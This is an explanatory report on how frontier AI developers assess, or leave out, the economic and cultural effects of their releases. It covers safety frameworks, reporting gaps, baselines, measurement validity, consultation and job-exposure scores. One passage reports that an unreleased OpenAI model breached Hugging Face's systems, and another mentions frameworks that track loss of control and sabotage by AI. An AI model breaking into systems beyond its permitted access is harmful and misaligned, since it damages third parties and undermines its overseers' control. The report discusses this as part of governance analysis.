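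The decline of the language isn't severe under OpenAI's definition, however much it matters to the speakers, because it causes no deaths and has no obvious dollar cost. The risk also isn't clearly new, since schooling, television and migration displaced languages long before frontier AI. The loss may be irreparable once no children speak the language, but a risk has to meet all five of OpenAI's criteria.

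OpenAI set strict criteria so that the worst dangers would get attention in proportion to their size, and it handles lesser harms in other safety work. That is reasonable for a hazard review, but the criteria select risks partly by how suddenly they arrive and how easily tests can detect them. An effect's absence from the list is therefore not evidence that it is small.

In April 2025 OpenAI removed one social risk, persuasion, from the framework. It argued that persuasion did not fit the criteria and that many of the problems needed systemic or societal solutions. The company said it would keep studying persuasion, prohibit the use of its products for political campaigning and investigate misuse. The same argument would apply to wages and languages. It is partly right, since no developer can solve either problem alone, but a developer can still measure its own contribution.

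A year later OpenAI addressed a closely related risk, harmful manipulation, in a second document. It wrote this document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet legal requirements in California and the EU. The framework also covers weapons, cyberattack and loss of control. Those are the four risks that the EU's code of practice requires signatories to assess. OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation exploratory and thinks that monitoring after release may work better than testing a model beforehand. Legal requirements can evidently lead a developer to include a social risk in its framework before anyone has a good test for it.

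When OpenAI published the new framework in May, it said the older one remained the foundation for how it manages the most serious risks (OpenAI, 2026). But in August OpenAI said it was rewriting the older framework because its models were approaching or reaching the highest thresholds, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). One of its unreleased models had breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The changes Axios describes concern security, monitoring and earlier safeguards, and none would add economic or cultural effects to the framework.

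### Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) also focuses on catastrophic risk, as do the policies of Google DeepMind and Meta, which METR compared in December 2025.

| Developer | Main subjects | How serious the harm must be |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattack, AI self-improvement | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage |
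| Anthropic | Chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by AI systems, automated research | Existential threats, or fundamental destabilisation of global systems |
| Google DeepMind | Weapons, cyberattack, harmful manipulation, automated AI research, AI with unintended goals | Severe harm |
| Meta | Cyberattack, chemical and biological weapons | A catastrophic outcome that the model would uniquely help to bring about |

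Anthropic acknowledges that catastrophic risks are not the only important ones and addresses other concerns through its usage policy and its research on societal impacts. That research can inform the public, but it is separate from the policy that governs release decisions.

One of Anthropic's thresholds covers AI that automates research in fields such as energy, robotics and weapons. The company worries about this partly because rapid progress in those fields could upset the balance of power between countries. For now, though, its evaluations in this area focus on the automation of AI research.

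Meta's use of the word "uniquely" would exclude most economic effects even if the company added jobs to its list. For example, if several models can already translate a novel, none of them is uniquely responsible for the effect on translators.

Some developers do consider benefits. Meta says it takes a model's benefits into account as well as its risks. Anthropic publishes Risk Reports, in which it explains whether it believes the benefits to the world justify the risks of training or releasing its models. But a developer can make that case with broad claims about medicine or science, so a reviewer should ask it to estimate how much people would gain and which groups would gain most.

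Anthropic has also stopped promising to keep its own models' risks acceptable regardless of what other developers do. It argues that if one developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would determine how fast AI develops. The argument is at least as strong for wages, since holding back a model does little for translators if a competitor sells a similar one. This is a good reason to prefer rules for the whole industry, but it hardly justifies skipping the assessment, which costs a developer far less than withholding a product.

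### How much developers report

Company frameworks also shape what goes into a system card. For each major release, OpenAI promises to publish the scope of its tests, the results for each tracked category and its reasons for releasing the model. OpenAI can add results on other subjects, but its framework doesn't require them.

Reuel and colleagues examined how much developers report about their models' social effects. They collected 186 reports that developers published with their models and 248 later sources, such as academic studies and public leaderboards. Outsiders alone produced 211 of the later sources. The researchers scored the material on the seven subjects that base-level evaluations cover, from bias to the labour of preparing data and moderating content.

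A score of 0 meant no reported evaluation, and 1 meant a vague mention, such as a statement that the developer checks for bias. A score of 2 meant concrete results with little explanation, and 3 meant results with enough detail to interpret.

Developers' reports scored 0.77 on average, while outside evaluations scored 2.64. The documents available at release seem even thinner, because the study's quarterly scores for the 186 release reports average about 0.56. In a statistical model, the odds of a higher score were about 9 to 106 times lower for developers than for outsiders, depending on the subject.

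Part of this gap probably comes from how the researchers found their sources. They found many outside studies by searching for evaluations of a particular subject, such as bias, and kept only the peer-reviewed ones. Such a study is almost bound to discuss its subject in detail, whereas a developer's report scored 0 on every subject it omitted. The comparison shows that release reports are thin, but not that outsiders cover everything well. Outside evaluators concentrate on popular American and Chinese models and give less prominent models much less scrutiny.

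The average scores of four large developers show which subjects they cover best.

| Subject | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bias and stereotypes | 1.47 | 1.22 | 2.00 | 1.50 |
| Sensitive content | 1.29 | 1.33 | 2.00 | 1.75 |
| Unequal performance | 1.18 | 0.67 | 1.33 | 0.75 |
| Environmental costs | 0.29 | 0.00 | 1.13 | 2.75 |
| Privacy | 0.47 | 0.11 | 1.27 | 0.50 |
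| Financial costs | 0.24 | 0.22 | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| Data and moderation labour | 0.24 | 0.00 | 0.67 | 0.00 |
| Overall | 0.74 | 0.51 | 1.30 | 1.18 |

Unequal performance and financial costs most directly affect who gains from a release, and none of the four developers averaged more than 1.33 on either. Lack of money can't fully explain these low scores, because on unequal performance the smaller company Cohere averaged 2.0 and BigScience, an international research collaboration, averaged 2.33.

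Only 15 of the 186 release reports (about 8%) covered the people who prepare data and moderate content. A reviewer who wants to know whether those workers bore an unfair share of a model's burdens has to rely on the developer, because only the developer knows how many people it used, in which countries and for which tasks.

Reporting has also declined over time, especially on environmental impact and bias. Meta described its bias tests well for its early models, OPT, Llama 1 and Llama 2, but mentioned them only vaguely for the latest model in the study. Across all developers, the average score on the seven subjects fell to 0.28 in the second quarter of 2025, the lowest since early 2022. It rose to 0.66 in the next quarter as reporting on bias and sensitive content recovered, though environmental reporting continued to fall. The 0.66 average covers only 11 models.

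These scores measure how fully a source describes its tests, not how good the tests are. A poor test described thoroughly could score 3, while an excellent one summed up in a sentence might score 1 or 2. The study also left out inequality, jobs and other society-level effects, so a developer could score 3 on all seven subjects without examining whose wages might fall or whether people would stop using a language.

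### Why developers report so little

Reuel and colleagues interviewed ten people from organisations that develop models. One, from a for-profit company, said that evaluations often run only if they help sell the product, directly affect business results or are required by regulation. The same person said that bias was not a priority and that, in the current political climate, "it's something we downplay". Another said that companies leave out environmental impacts because the subject has become touchy and they don't want to look bad.

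Sensitive content gets more attention than unequal performance for commercial reasons. Interviewees said that businesses worry that an abusive chatbot will damage their reputation, and already treat this as a corporate risk. Unequal performance is less likely to embarrass them because it is harder for customers to notice than an insult, which they can screenshot and post. For example, a customer who gets weak legal advice in Tagalog may never learn that the English version was better.

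Interviewees also gave practical reasons, including a shortage of research staff, a lack of meaningful tests for most social effects and the time it takes to design new ones. Ten people can't represent the whole industry, and the researchers had trouble recruiting anyone outside Europe and North America. Still, the interviewees' accounts fit the published record.

Reviewers need to know whether a developer cannot report an impact or has chosen not to. Leaving out environmental impacts is largely a choice, since several developers used to report them. There are far fewer reliable methods for assessing privacy and moderation labour. Among distributive impacts, developers can easily report what the same text costs in different languages, so a rule requiring this could produce results quickly. Wage forecasts need better methods first, and without them a reporting rule would probably produce a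 few vague paragraphs.

The interviewees suggested standard reporting templates, automated measurement tools and legislation. Reuel and colleagues also recommend "safe harbours", rules that would protect companies from legal penalties when they report problems in good faith. These rules would help most when a developer already has an unwelcome result and is afraid to publish it, but they would do little to make developers run the tests.

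### Which tests exist, and who runs them

Even developers that want to report more have few ready-made tests for some subjects. *Gaps in the Safety Evaluation of Generative AI* (Rauh, Marchal and colleagues, 2024) reviewed more than 200 safety evaluations and found few for anything other than text, and none for several ethical and social risks. Most of the evaluations also examined the model without considering the setting in which people use it. All the reviewers worked at Google DeepMind, so at least one large developer has known about these gaps since 2024.

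New tests can fill some of the gaps. A developer can write test questions for an image generator much as it does for a chatbot, and researchers may already have written tests for some of the missing risks. The lack of attention to the setting in which a model is used is harder to correct, because questions put to a model cannot show how, for example, a law firm will reorganise its work.

Developers run most of the tests that their system cards cite. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traces every evaluation in 75 public system cards to the organisation that ran it and that organisation's funders. Of 519 evaluations, 68% were internal. The same outside evaluators appear in several developers' cards, and some receive money from developers whose models they help to evaluate. Much of the funding comes from a small group of philanthropic, corporate and government sources.

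Developers have the best access to their models, so their internal tests aren't necessarily worse than outside ones. But outsiders are more likely to look for results that the developer would prefer not to find. Outsiders have also done the most detailed work on social effects, but much of it appears only after release, so whoever decides whether to release a model sees mostly the developer's own evidence.

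Because funding is concentrated, a few funders can also influence which subjects get tested. If they care mainly about biological weapons and loss of control, tests related to language or pay will stay scarce even if developers welcome outside evaluators. A government that wants a wider review may have to fund those tests itself.

To judge whether a new system card covers distributive or cultural impacts, a reader can look for results broken down by language or group, evidence on how people use earlier models, and an explanation of how any of this affected the terms of release. Length is a poor guide, because a card can contain hundreds of pages on hazards and nothing on either subject. It also helps to know who ran each test and who paid for it.

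### The New Delhi commitments

At the India AI Impact Summit in February 2026, AI companies made voluntary promises on two subjects that their safety frameworks mostly don't cover. They included leading frontier developers and Indian firms such as Sarvam, according to Outlook Business' *AI Firms, Indian Innovators Make 'New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments'*.

The companies promised to study how people use AI. Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit* reports that the aim is to give policymakers evidence about jobs, skills, productivity and economic change. The Asia Group, a consultancy, says the companies are to publish anonymised, combined findings by the next AI summit. They also promised to improve how they assess AI systems in different languages, cultures and local settings. The Asia Group expects them to report their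 progress through existing schemes, such as the reporting framework of the Hiroshima AI Process, which the G7 began.

The usage data could give reviewers a baseline. Suppose translation accounts for 4% of people's use of a developer's models before a release and 7% a few months later. If total use has not fallen, people are using AI for more translation, and a reviewer should find out whether translators are losing work. But the figures will be less useful if companies combine several models or countries, and data published to coincide with a summit will arrive long after many releases.

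The promise on languages and cultures fits a pre-deployment review better, because a developer can test a model in Tamil or Swahili before anyone uses it. The results would show directly who gets worse service. But a company could keep this promise and still release a model that works badly in Tamil, since it has promised only to improve its assessments, not to reach a particular standard.

Both promises are voluntary, as was most of the environmental reporting that developers cut back. Companies might become equally reluctant to publish usage data if it showed signs that people were losing work. Governments could make it harder to withhold this data by agreeing on a common format and fixed publication dates before the first unfavorable figures appear.

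## Defining the release, the groups affected and the comparison

Before estimating how a release will affect wages or languages, an assessor has to define what the developer is releasing, whom it might affect and what to compare it with. These choices can determine the result. One model may add little to a market full of rivals, even if it and its rivals together cause a large change. A profession may also gain on average while thousands of its members lose.

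Four public templates help with this work. ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence (AI) — AI system impact assessment* (2025), international standard 42005, is for any organisation that develops, provides or uses AI. The Council of Europe's *HUDERIA Methodology and Model* (2026) is voluntary and covers human rights, democracy and the rule of law. UNESCO's *Ethical Impact Assessment* (2023) is mainly for officials who buy AI systems. UNESCO piloted it with public and private institutions in Latin America, according to Apolitical's *Piloting UNESCO's Ethical Impact Assessment for public sector AI*. Canadian federal departments must complete the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* when they automate administrative decisions. All four are easiest to use on a system with a known purpose, so they need adapting for a frontier model.

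### What the developer is releasing

The assessor first writes down the terms of the release. For the hypothetical model that gives cheap legal advice, the description might look like this.

| Feature | Entry | What depends on it |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | Drafts letters and court forms, explains tenancy law | Which of lawyers' tasks the model could take over |
| Price | $20 a month, with five free questions a week | Which tenants can afford it |
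| Countries | The United States, the Philippines and ten others | Whose law the model has to know |
| Languages | Strong in English and Spanish, weaker in Tagalog | Who gets worse advice |
| Weights | Closed | Whether the developer can correct or withdraw the model |
| Older service | Closes after three months | Who will have to switch |

UNESCO's template also covers who the users are, whether they can opt out, and how widely the buyer will deploy the system. Its list of sectors includes "general purpose", which a frontier developer could truthfully select without telling the assessor how people will use the model. The developer could more usefully list the most common uses of its previous model, along with foreseeable uses it doesn't intend. ISO/IEC 42005 has separate headings for intended and unintended uses.

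The description can go out of date before the release. Canadian departments complete their assessment at the start of design and again before the system goes into operation, to check that the assessment matches what they built. If a developer raises the price or adds a country after the assessment, somebody should revisit the affected parts.

Publishing the weights changes the most, partly because nobody can recall the model afterwards. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, a joint project of the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out that the developer also can no longer see how people use the model, and that its corrections reach only those who choose to install them.

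Open weights have distributive benefits too. Speakers of a neglected language can adapt the model themselves, and small companies can compete with large ones. But Tse and colleagues note that running and modifying the largest models takes substantial computing power and expertise. They make this point about criminals, but it applies equally to a language community with no money. An assessor should therefore ask which groups could afford to adapt the model. The assessor should also treat a later decision to publish the weights as a new release.

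### From a feature of the model to an effect on people

The next step is to trace how something in the description leads to a gain or loss for somebody. Data & Society's *Assembling Accountability*, a study of impact assessment in five fields, distinguishes impacts, which assessors measure, from harms, which people experience. If a hiring program makes more mistakes about women than about men, the impact is the difference in error rates, and the harm is that a woman unfairly misses out on a job.

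Metcalf, Moss and colleagues warn in *Algorithmic Impact Assessments and Accountability* that organisations tend to choose impacts that are convenient to measure but only loosely related to the harm. They use pollution to show how combining expertise can close this gap. A chemist knows how a toxin moves through groundwater, a doctor knows what it does to the body, and a developmental psychologist knows how exposure affects children's learning. Together they can connect the toxin level in a well to a child's difficulties at school.

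A path from the legal-advice model to junior lawyers also needs several kinds of evidence.

| Link in the path | Who decides | Evidence available before release |
|---|---|---|
| The model drafts routine documents well | The developer | Drafts graded by experienced lawyers |
| Law firms buy it for this work | Managers | Sales of earlier models, interviews |
| Junior lawyers get less drafting to do | Partners | Time records at firms that use earlier models |
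| Firms hire fewer trainees | Partners | Hiring at firms with and without AI |
| Fewer people learn the profession | Firms and law schools | Very little |

Suppose tests confirm the first link, and the team thinks that each of the other four is 70% likely if the previous ones hold. The chance that the whole path holds is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 24%. A path made of likely steps can be unlikely as a whole, which is easy to miss when someone tells it as a story. The team should also draw paths that lead to the opposite outcome. For example, cheaper drafting might attract clients who could never afford a lawyer, so that firms need more trainees.

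The model can have all of these effects without malfunctioning. Data & Society uses the term "specification dilemma" for the fact that a system can do harm either by failing or by working as its makers intended. A facial recognition error can lead to a wrongful arrest, but even accurate facial recognition can discourage people from joining a protest. Junior lawyers would probably lose more work to a good legal model than to a bad one. Accuracy tests detect only the harms that come from failure.

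### Which groups to separate

An assessor who treats lawyers as one group could easily miss the effects on junior lawyers. The table shows invented changes in yearly earnings for a profession of 100,000 people.

| Group | People | Average change | Total change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partners | 20,000 | +$30,000 | +$600 million |
| Other experienced lawyers | 50,000 | +$2,000 | +$100 million |
| Junior lawyers | 30,000 | −$15,000 | −$450 million |
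| All lawyers | 100,000 | +$2,500 | +$250 million |

The average lawyer gains $2,500, while almost a third of the profession loses $15,000 each.

Results for one characteristic at a time can also hide how a system treats people who combine two. UNESCO cites a 2018 study in which Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested commercial programs that guess a person's gender from a photograph. The error rate reached 34.7% for darker-skinned women but never exceeded 0.8% for lighter-skinned men. Results for all women, or for everyone with darker skin, would have hidden how badly the programs served darker-skinned women. UNESCO therefore asks teams whether they have tested groups that combine several characteristics.

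The templates also help identify affected groups. The Council of Europe recommends including people who are at disproportionate risk, especially vulnerable, or least able to influence the system. UNESCO adds those with the greatest need for the tool. This matters because a distributive assessment should also include people who may gain, such as tenants without a lawyer.

Assessors need to measure the share of a small group that a system harms, as well as the number of people. The Council of Europe calls this share the "level of exposure", which is different from an occupation's exposure. If a fault affects one million of a language's 100 million speakers, the level is 1%. If it affects 45,000 of another language's 50,000 speakers, the level is 90%. An assessor who ranked these two problems only by the number of people affected would put the smaller language last.

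The more finely a team divides people, the less data it has on each group. If it tests forty groups that a model treats alike, using the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, it should expect about two to show a difference by chance. The best guide to choosing groups is the causal path from the release to its effects on people. For legal advice, that path gives the team reason to compare people by language, income and career stage, but little reason to compare them by handedness. The team should publish its groups before it sees the results, so that nobody can later merge two of them to hide a loss.

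### Marginal and cumulative baselines

A marginal assessment measures what a release adds beyond the rival models and other technology already in use. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) develops such a framework for the misuse of open models. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) lists its six steps: specify the threat, examine the existing risk, examine the existing defences, present evidence of the added risk, judge how hard that risk is to defend against, and state the uncertainties and assumptions.

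This order is also useful for assessing impacts other than misuse. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) likewise starts by estimating the risk without language models, using historical rates and case studies, and then adds the models. Its researchers also altered three of the twelve probabilities they sent to a cybersecurity expert, to test the review. A team forecasting wages could plant false figures in the same way to find out whether its experts are checking them.

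A cumulative assessment compares the world after a release with a world that has neither the new model nor others like it. Suppose law firms would hire 10,000 trainees a year if no legal models were on sale. With four similar models on sale they hire 7,200, and with a fifth they would hire 7,100. The marginal effect of the fifth release is a loss of 100 places a year, and the cumulative effect of all five is a loss of 2,900.

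Marginal assessment is misleading here because the models can replace each other. If any one of the five disappeared, its customers would switch to another, and firms would hire only about 100 more trainees. Five marginal assessments, even if done honestly, would therefore account for 500 lost places in total and miss the other 2,400.

Comparing a release with existing models can also mislead when each release goes a little further than the last. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) calls this the "boiling frog" problem. If ten successive releases each reduce hiring by 3%, hiring falls by about 26% in total, yet a rule that limits each release to a 5% reduction would allow all ten. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) considers existing models an especially poor baseline for open weights, which nobody can withdraw if the total risk grows too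 large.

Cumulative assessment has the opposite weakness. If an official blamed all 2,900 lost places on the fifth model and blocked it, firms would hire only 100 more trainees. Tenants would lose any benefit the fifth model added.

Whoever decides on a single release should look mainly at the marginal effect, while a government planning law school places or unemployment insurance needs the cumulative effect. An assessment should report both and use the same baseline for gains and losses. Otherwise a developer could count all the savings that AI brings to tenants but only its own small share of the lost jobs. A fixed reference year also helps, because it keeps the baseline from getting worse with each release.

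If a rival is about to sell a similar model, the release mainly makes its effects happen sooner. If the rival's model would follow three months later, the developer is responsible for three months of extra savings and losses, unless its release also pushes the rival to hurry.

Environmental assessors often add a third comparison, with an alternative version of the project. When the oil company Anadarko wanted to drill dozens of gas wells in Wyoming in 2014, its consultants compared the plan with no construction and with a smaller project, according to Data & Society. An AI assessor could compare the planned release with one that starts in fewer countries, or one that waits until the Tagalog advice improves. Developers can act on this comparison more easily than on a choice between releasing the model and abandoning it.

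All these baselines are partly guesswork. Data & Society observes that people find it hard to argue for an uncertain alternative against a definite project, which favours going ahead. Describing the alternative in as much detail as the release makes the comparison fairer.

### Turning "cultural harm" into something measurable

"Cultural harm" could mean the loss of a language or a glut of similar-looking illustrations, so two assessors may test different things under the same name. Social scientists have long had this problem with concepts such as democracy and ideology. *Position* (Wallach, Desai and colleagues, 2025) adapts one of their solutions to AI, separating four levels. The table applies these levels to the paper's own example and to an invented study of Welsh.

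| Level | Demeaning text | Cultural harm |
|---|---|---|
| Background concept: everything people mean by the term | All text that demeans any social group | Any damage to a group's language, customs or creative work |
| Systematised concept: an explicit definition tied to things one can observe | Phrases that liken women, people over 40 or disabled people to animals, objects or diseases | Children in Welsh-speaking homes speak less Welsh because they use an AI tutor |
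| Measurement instruments: the procedures for observing them | Guidelines for people who count the phrases, and a rule for adding up the counts | Week-long diaries from families who received the tutor at random and families who did not |
| Measurements: the results | Number of such phrases in a sample of the model's answers | Hours of Welsh a week: 20 without the tutor, 17 with it |

Wallach and colleagues find that AI researchers often jump from the first level to the third. StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, two widely used tests of stereotyping, define a stereotype only loosely. The crowdworkers who helped build them had to decide for themselves, for example, whether a true generalisation about a group counts as one.

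Writing the definition separately also lets more people challenge it. Few Welsh-speaking parents could criticise a scoring program, but any of them could object that the definition ignores songs or chapel. In the example of demeaning text, disabled people might point out that the researchers left out a pattern they know well, being called "inspirational".

The framework includes seven ways to check whether a measurement is valid. An assessor can ask whether it looks reasonable, covers the important parts of the concept, and agrees with other good measures of the same thing. In the Welsh study, checking for agreement might mean comparing the diaries with teachers' observations. The measurement should also differ from measures of other things. If children with the tutor talk less in every language, the diaries have measured quietness rather than a move away from Welsh.

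Two more checks are whether the results fit what researchers already know and whether they predict related events, such as which language the children speak with friends a year later. The last check covers the consequences of measuring, such as a school responding to the study by dropping a tutor that was helping its pupils with mathematics.

No formula determines when a measure is valid enough, though Wallach and colleagues want a higher standard where more is at stake. The framework doesn't settle disagreements about culture either. Someone who thinks the real loss is in Welsh poetry will not accept a study of conversation at home, however good it is. But the disagreement is then about a written definition, and the assessor can decide whether to run a second study.

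### Bringing in the people affected

Outsiders can contribute at every step so far, and different methods suit different purposes.

| Method | What it adds | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Survey | How common a view is | People may have no experience of the model, and small groups disappear in the total |
| Citizens' panel | What people think after hearing evidence and each other | The organiser chooses the questions and the briefings |
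| Community review | Harms that only those affected would recognise | Scattered groups may have no agreed representatives |
| Collective drafting | Rules that a developer can use in training | A search for consensus can remove minority concerns |

Meta held a form of citizens' panel with Stanford University in October 2023. About 1,500 people from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States discussed how chatbots should behave, and answered the same questions before and after. Most participants in each country thought that chatbots should be able to use a person's past conversations, as long as the person knew. That condition makes the answer more useful than a plain yes or no, but the panel did not cover jobs or languages.

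In the same year, Anthropic and the nonprofit Collective Intelligence Project asked about 1,000 American adults to propose rules for a chatbot and vote on each other's proposals. The participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The organisers kept statements that had support across groups with different opinions, turned them into a set of principles and trained a model on them.

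About half of the ideas in the public's version matched Anthropic's own principles, but the public's version put more weight on objectivity and on access for disabled people. The model trained on it showed less bias in nine categories than a model trained on the company's principles, and did about as well in language and mathematics. Anthropic later added a principle on disability rights to those it used for its commercial models. The public therefore had a small influence, and Anthropic decided how much. The method favours rules that few people oppose, so it would probably not resolve a conflict between tenants and lawyers.

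Consultation can miss the main harm, as it did in Myanmar. In 2018, after more than half a million Rohingya had fled violence there, Facebook hired the consultancy Business for Social Responsibility to study the company's effects on human rights in the country. The consultants visited Myanmar and interviewed about 60 people who were potentially affected or otherwise involved. They recommended that Facebook adopt a human rights policy and carry out similar studies in other high-risk markets. But their report described harm to abstract rights, such as security and privacy, and Data & Society notes that it never used the word "refugee" or a common synonym.

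Critics often call such exercises token consultation. Data & Society distinguishes perfunctory consultation, which cannot change anything, from exploitative consultation, in which people give their time and knowledge without recognition or pay. Consultation can also exclude people who can't afford to take part. The voluntary guidelines for projects on Indigenous lands address some of these problems by having the parties fund communities' participation.

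Teams using UNESCO's template must state in advance how much people's views will influence the project, which is the most direct test of whether a consultation is token. A developer could go further and publish what participants asked for, what it changed and why it refused the rest. Even if it refused many requests, this would be more informative than evidence that a workshop took place.

### What the templates leave out

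The templates differ most in how they handle comparison and participation.

| Step | ISO/IEC 42005 | HUDERIA | UNESCO | Canada |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release | Uses, places and languages | Purpose, setting and data | Users, sector, scale and underlying models | Type of decision, algorithm and data |
| Groups | Directly affected and other interested parties | Vulnerable people and those with little influence | Those with most need and least power | Clients, including those with overlapping disadvantages |
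| Comparison | No separate heading | Existing solutions, marginal risk and combined effects | Options without AI, and simpler AI | Reasons for automating |
| Participation | No separate heading | Five-step process | Plan that states how much influence people will have | Four scored questions |

HUDERIA is the best starting point for a frontier model because its users consider the risk a system adds and the effects it has alongside similar systems. They also record benefits. HUDERIA does not include a method for estimating wages or defining a cultural loss.

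The Canadian tool is the easiest to apply consistently. Its 65 risk questions are worth up to 169 points, and the total determines which of four levels a system is assigned. Another 41 questions about precautions are worth up to 77 points, and a department that earns at least 80% of those points can reduce its risk score by 15%.

However, consultation accounts for only 10 of the 77 points. A department that consulted nobody but took every other precaution would score 67 points, or 87%, and would get the full reduction. In a separate guide to peer review, the Government of Canada (2025) recommends including people from affected groups where possible, but this does not change how the points are scored.

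The rule for missing information is a bigger problem. When officials don't know an answer, the instructions require them to choose the option with the lowest score. This sensibly gives no credit for unknown precautions, but it also makes a system look safer the less its owners know about its risks. So much is unknown about a frontier model that its developer could get a reassuring total largely because it didn't know the answers. Anyone who borrows the tool should count unknown risks separately.

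### Who assesses and who is answerable

Even a good template has little effect if nobody has to act on the answers. *Assembling Accountability* distinguishes between the actor, who runs the project; the assessor, who studies it; and the forum, which can question the actor and impose consequences. In Wyoming, Anadarko was the actor, its consultants were the assessors, and the federal Bureau of Land Management was the forum, because it could refuse a permit. Facebook hired outside assessors for Myanmar, but no outside body could make it follow their advice. By this standard, a voluntary audit can be valuable without making a company accountable.

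When distributive and cultural impacts are assessed, a frontier developer is usually the party under assessment, the main assessor and the only body that judges the results. Hiring a consultancy changes only who does the assessing, and a consultancy that wants more work has a reason to be lenient. The EU's fundamental rights assessments will at least go to a public authority.

A developer that wants its assessment to be taken seriously can name outside reviewers before the work begins, such as a labour ministry for the job forecasts and a language authority for the tests in Welsh. The developer would give them its evidence as well as its conclusions, and commit to answering their objections in public before the release date. Neither body could stop the release unless a law gave it that power, but both could show that the developer had chosen a convenient baseline or left out an affected group.

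## Estimating who gains and who loses economically

A labour ministry can check a developer's job forecast only if it knows how the developer made it. Economists have several methods, from quickly scoring which occupations a model could affect to simulating a whole economy. An assessor would normally start with the quick methods and use the results to decide where a slower study is worthwhile.

### Exposure scores

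Many scores of occupations' exposure build on *GPTs are GPTs*, which Tyna Eloundou and colleagues released in 2023. They took tasks from O*NET, the US Labor Department's database of occupations, and had people and GPT-4 sort them. They called a task directly exposed if a language model alone could at least halve the time it takes to do equally well. If that would require extra software built on the model, the task was indirectly exposed. The score for an occupation is:

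exposure = directly exposed share + δ × indirectly exposed share

The assessor chooses δ, the weight between 0 and 1 given to tasks that a model could speed up only with extra software. Suppose a model could speed up three of a paralegal's ten tasks alone and four more with extra software. The paralegal's exposure is 0.3 if δ is 0, 0.5 if δ is 0.5, and 0.7 if δ is 1.

The method needs little more than a list of tasks and a description of the model, so an assessor can use it well before release. It clearly separates broad kinds of work. In *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (2026), average exposure ranges from 0.07 in construction and mining to 0.74 in computing and mathematics.

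It is less dependable on how exposure varies with pay, which is the question a distributive assessment most needs to answer. *Who Counts as Exposed?* (2026) compares the published scores with a recalibrated version. The table gives the share of American workers in occupations that score above 0.5.

| Workers by wage | Published scores | Recalibrated scores |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest-paid fifth | 4.7% | 0.5% |
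| Second fifth | 33.7% | 23.9% |
| Middle fifth | 25.2% | 21.9% |
| Fourth fifth | 40.8% | 30.6% |
| Highest-paid fifth | 34.2% | 38.4% |

The fourth pay quintile is the most exposed on the published scores, but the top quintile is the most exposed on the recalibrated scores. The result depends largely on how raters treat tasks that need extra software. The published scores put 41% of tasks in that class, while the models that re-rated the tasks put 12% to 24% there. An assessor should use at least two sets of scores and report where they disagree.

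Different measures agree on the general pattern. *Dull, Dirty, Dangerous?* (2026) finds a correlation of 0.83 between two widely used ones. It also finds that exposed occupations tend to score lower for dull, dirty and dangerous conditions, even compared with others in the same broad family. A displaced office worker who finds another job at the same pay may therefore end up with worse conditions, which wage data would not show.

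An assessor also can't tell from an occupation's exposure score whether its pay will rise or fall. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) cites research by the economists David Autor and Neil Thompson that explains why. When a machine takes over an occupation's simpler tasks, the remaining job requires more expertise and pays more. If the machine takes over the expert tasks instead, more people can do the job and its pay falls. Pay can rise in one occupation with a score of 0.5 and fall in another with the same score, so the assessor has to look at which tasks make up the score.

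### Tests on real work tasks

Exposure scores record what raters think a model could do. Evaluators measure its actual abilities by giving it real work, and current tests give very different results because they contain different work.

OpenAI's 2025 benchmark GDPval tests models on tasks from 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to American GDP. Experienced professionals based the tasks on their own work, such as a legal brief or a nursing care plan. Other professionals then compared a model's result with a human's without knowing which was which. In December 2025, GPT-5.2's results matched or beat the human's in 70.9% of comparisons, and later models scored above 80%. EconoTimes reported in October 2026 that OpenAI had given no GDPval result for GPT-6 Astra, so the published scores lag behind the best models.

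The Remote Labor Index tests AI systems on whole freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. *AI Exposure Scores* (2026) contrasts the index, which tracks what AI systems demonstrably do, with scores based on raters' estimates. When the index began in October 2025, the best system did acceptable work on 2.5% of the projects. Several generations of models have come out since then, so an assessor should run the new model on the projects instead of relying on that figure.

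Two results from November 2026 are more current. The research firm SemiAnalysis launched a test of difficult professional work, on which the best model scored 12% (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026, *GDPx*). Later that month GPT-6.2 Astra took first place, though it did badly at software engineering (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026, *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*). Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that the research group Epoch AI gave six models tasks from its own work, and that none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

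A model can beat a professional at a well-defined task when all the files are supplied and still fail at a job that lasts a week. Both results are useful, but their average would mean very little.

The choice of tasks also determines whose work the test covers. Kan and colleagues argue that choosing fields by their share of GDP is a mistake, because frontier models will have most of their impact in a few lucrative ones. They cover chip design, quantitative trading and nine other fields, and deliberately leave out government and real estate. That selection makes sense for tracking the frontier, but an assessor of distributive impact needs a test that includes work many people do for modest pay. GDPval comes closer, but it favours occupations with large total wages.

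Even a good success rate doesn't show whether employers will use a model. Suppose an employer lets the model try each task, has a person check the result, and pays someone to do the task by hand whenever the model fails. This saves money if:

cost of the attempt + cost of checking < success rate × cost of doing the task by hand

If a lawyer's draft costs $200, a model's attempt costs $5 and checking it costs $60, using the model saves money when more than 32.5% of its drafts succeed. If checking costs $180, more than 92.5% must succeed. This assumes that the checker catches every failure, which is optimistic for legal advice.

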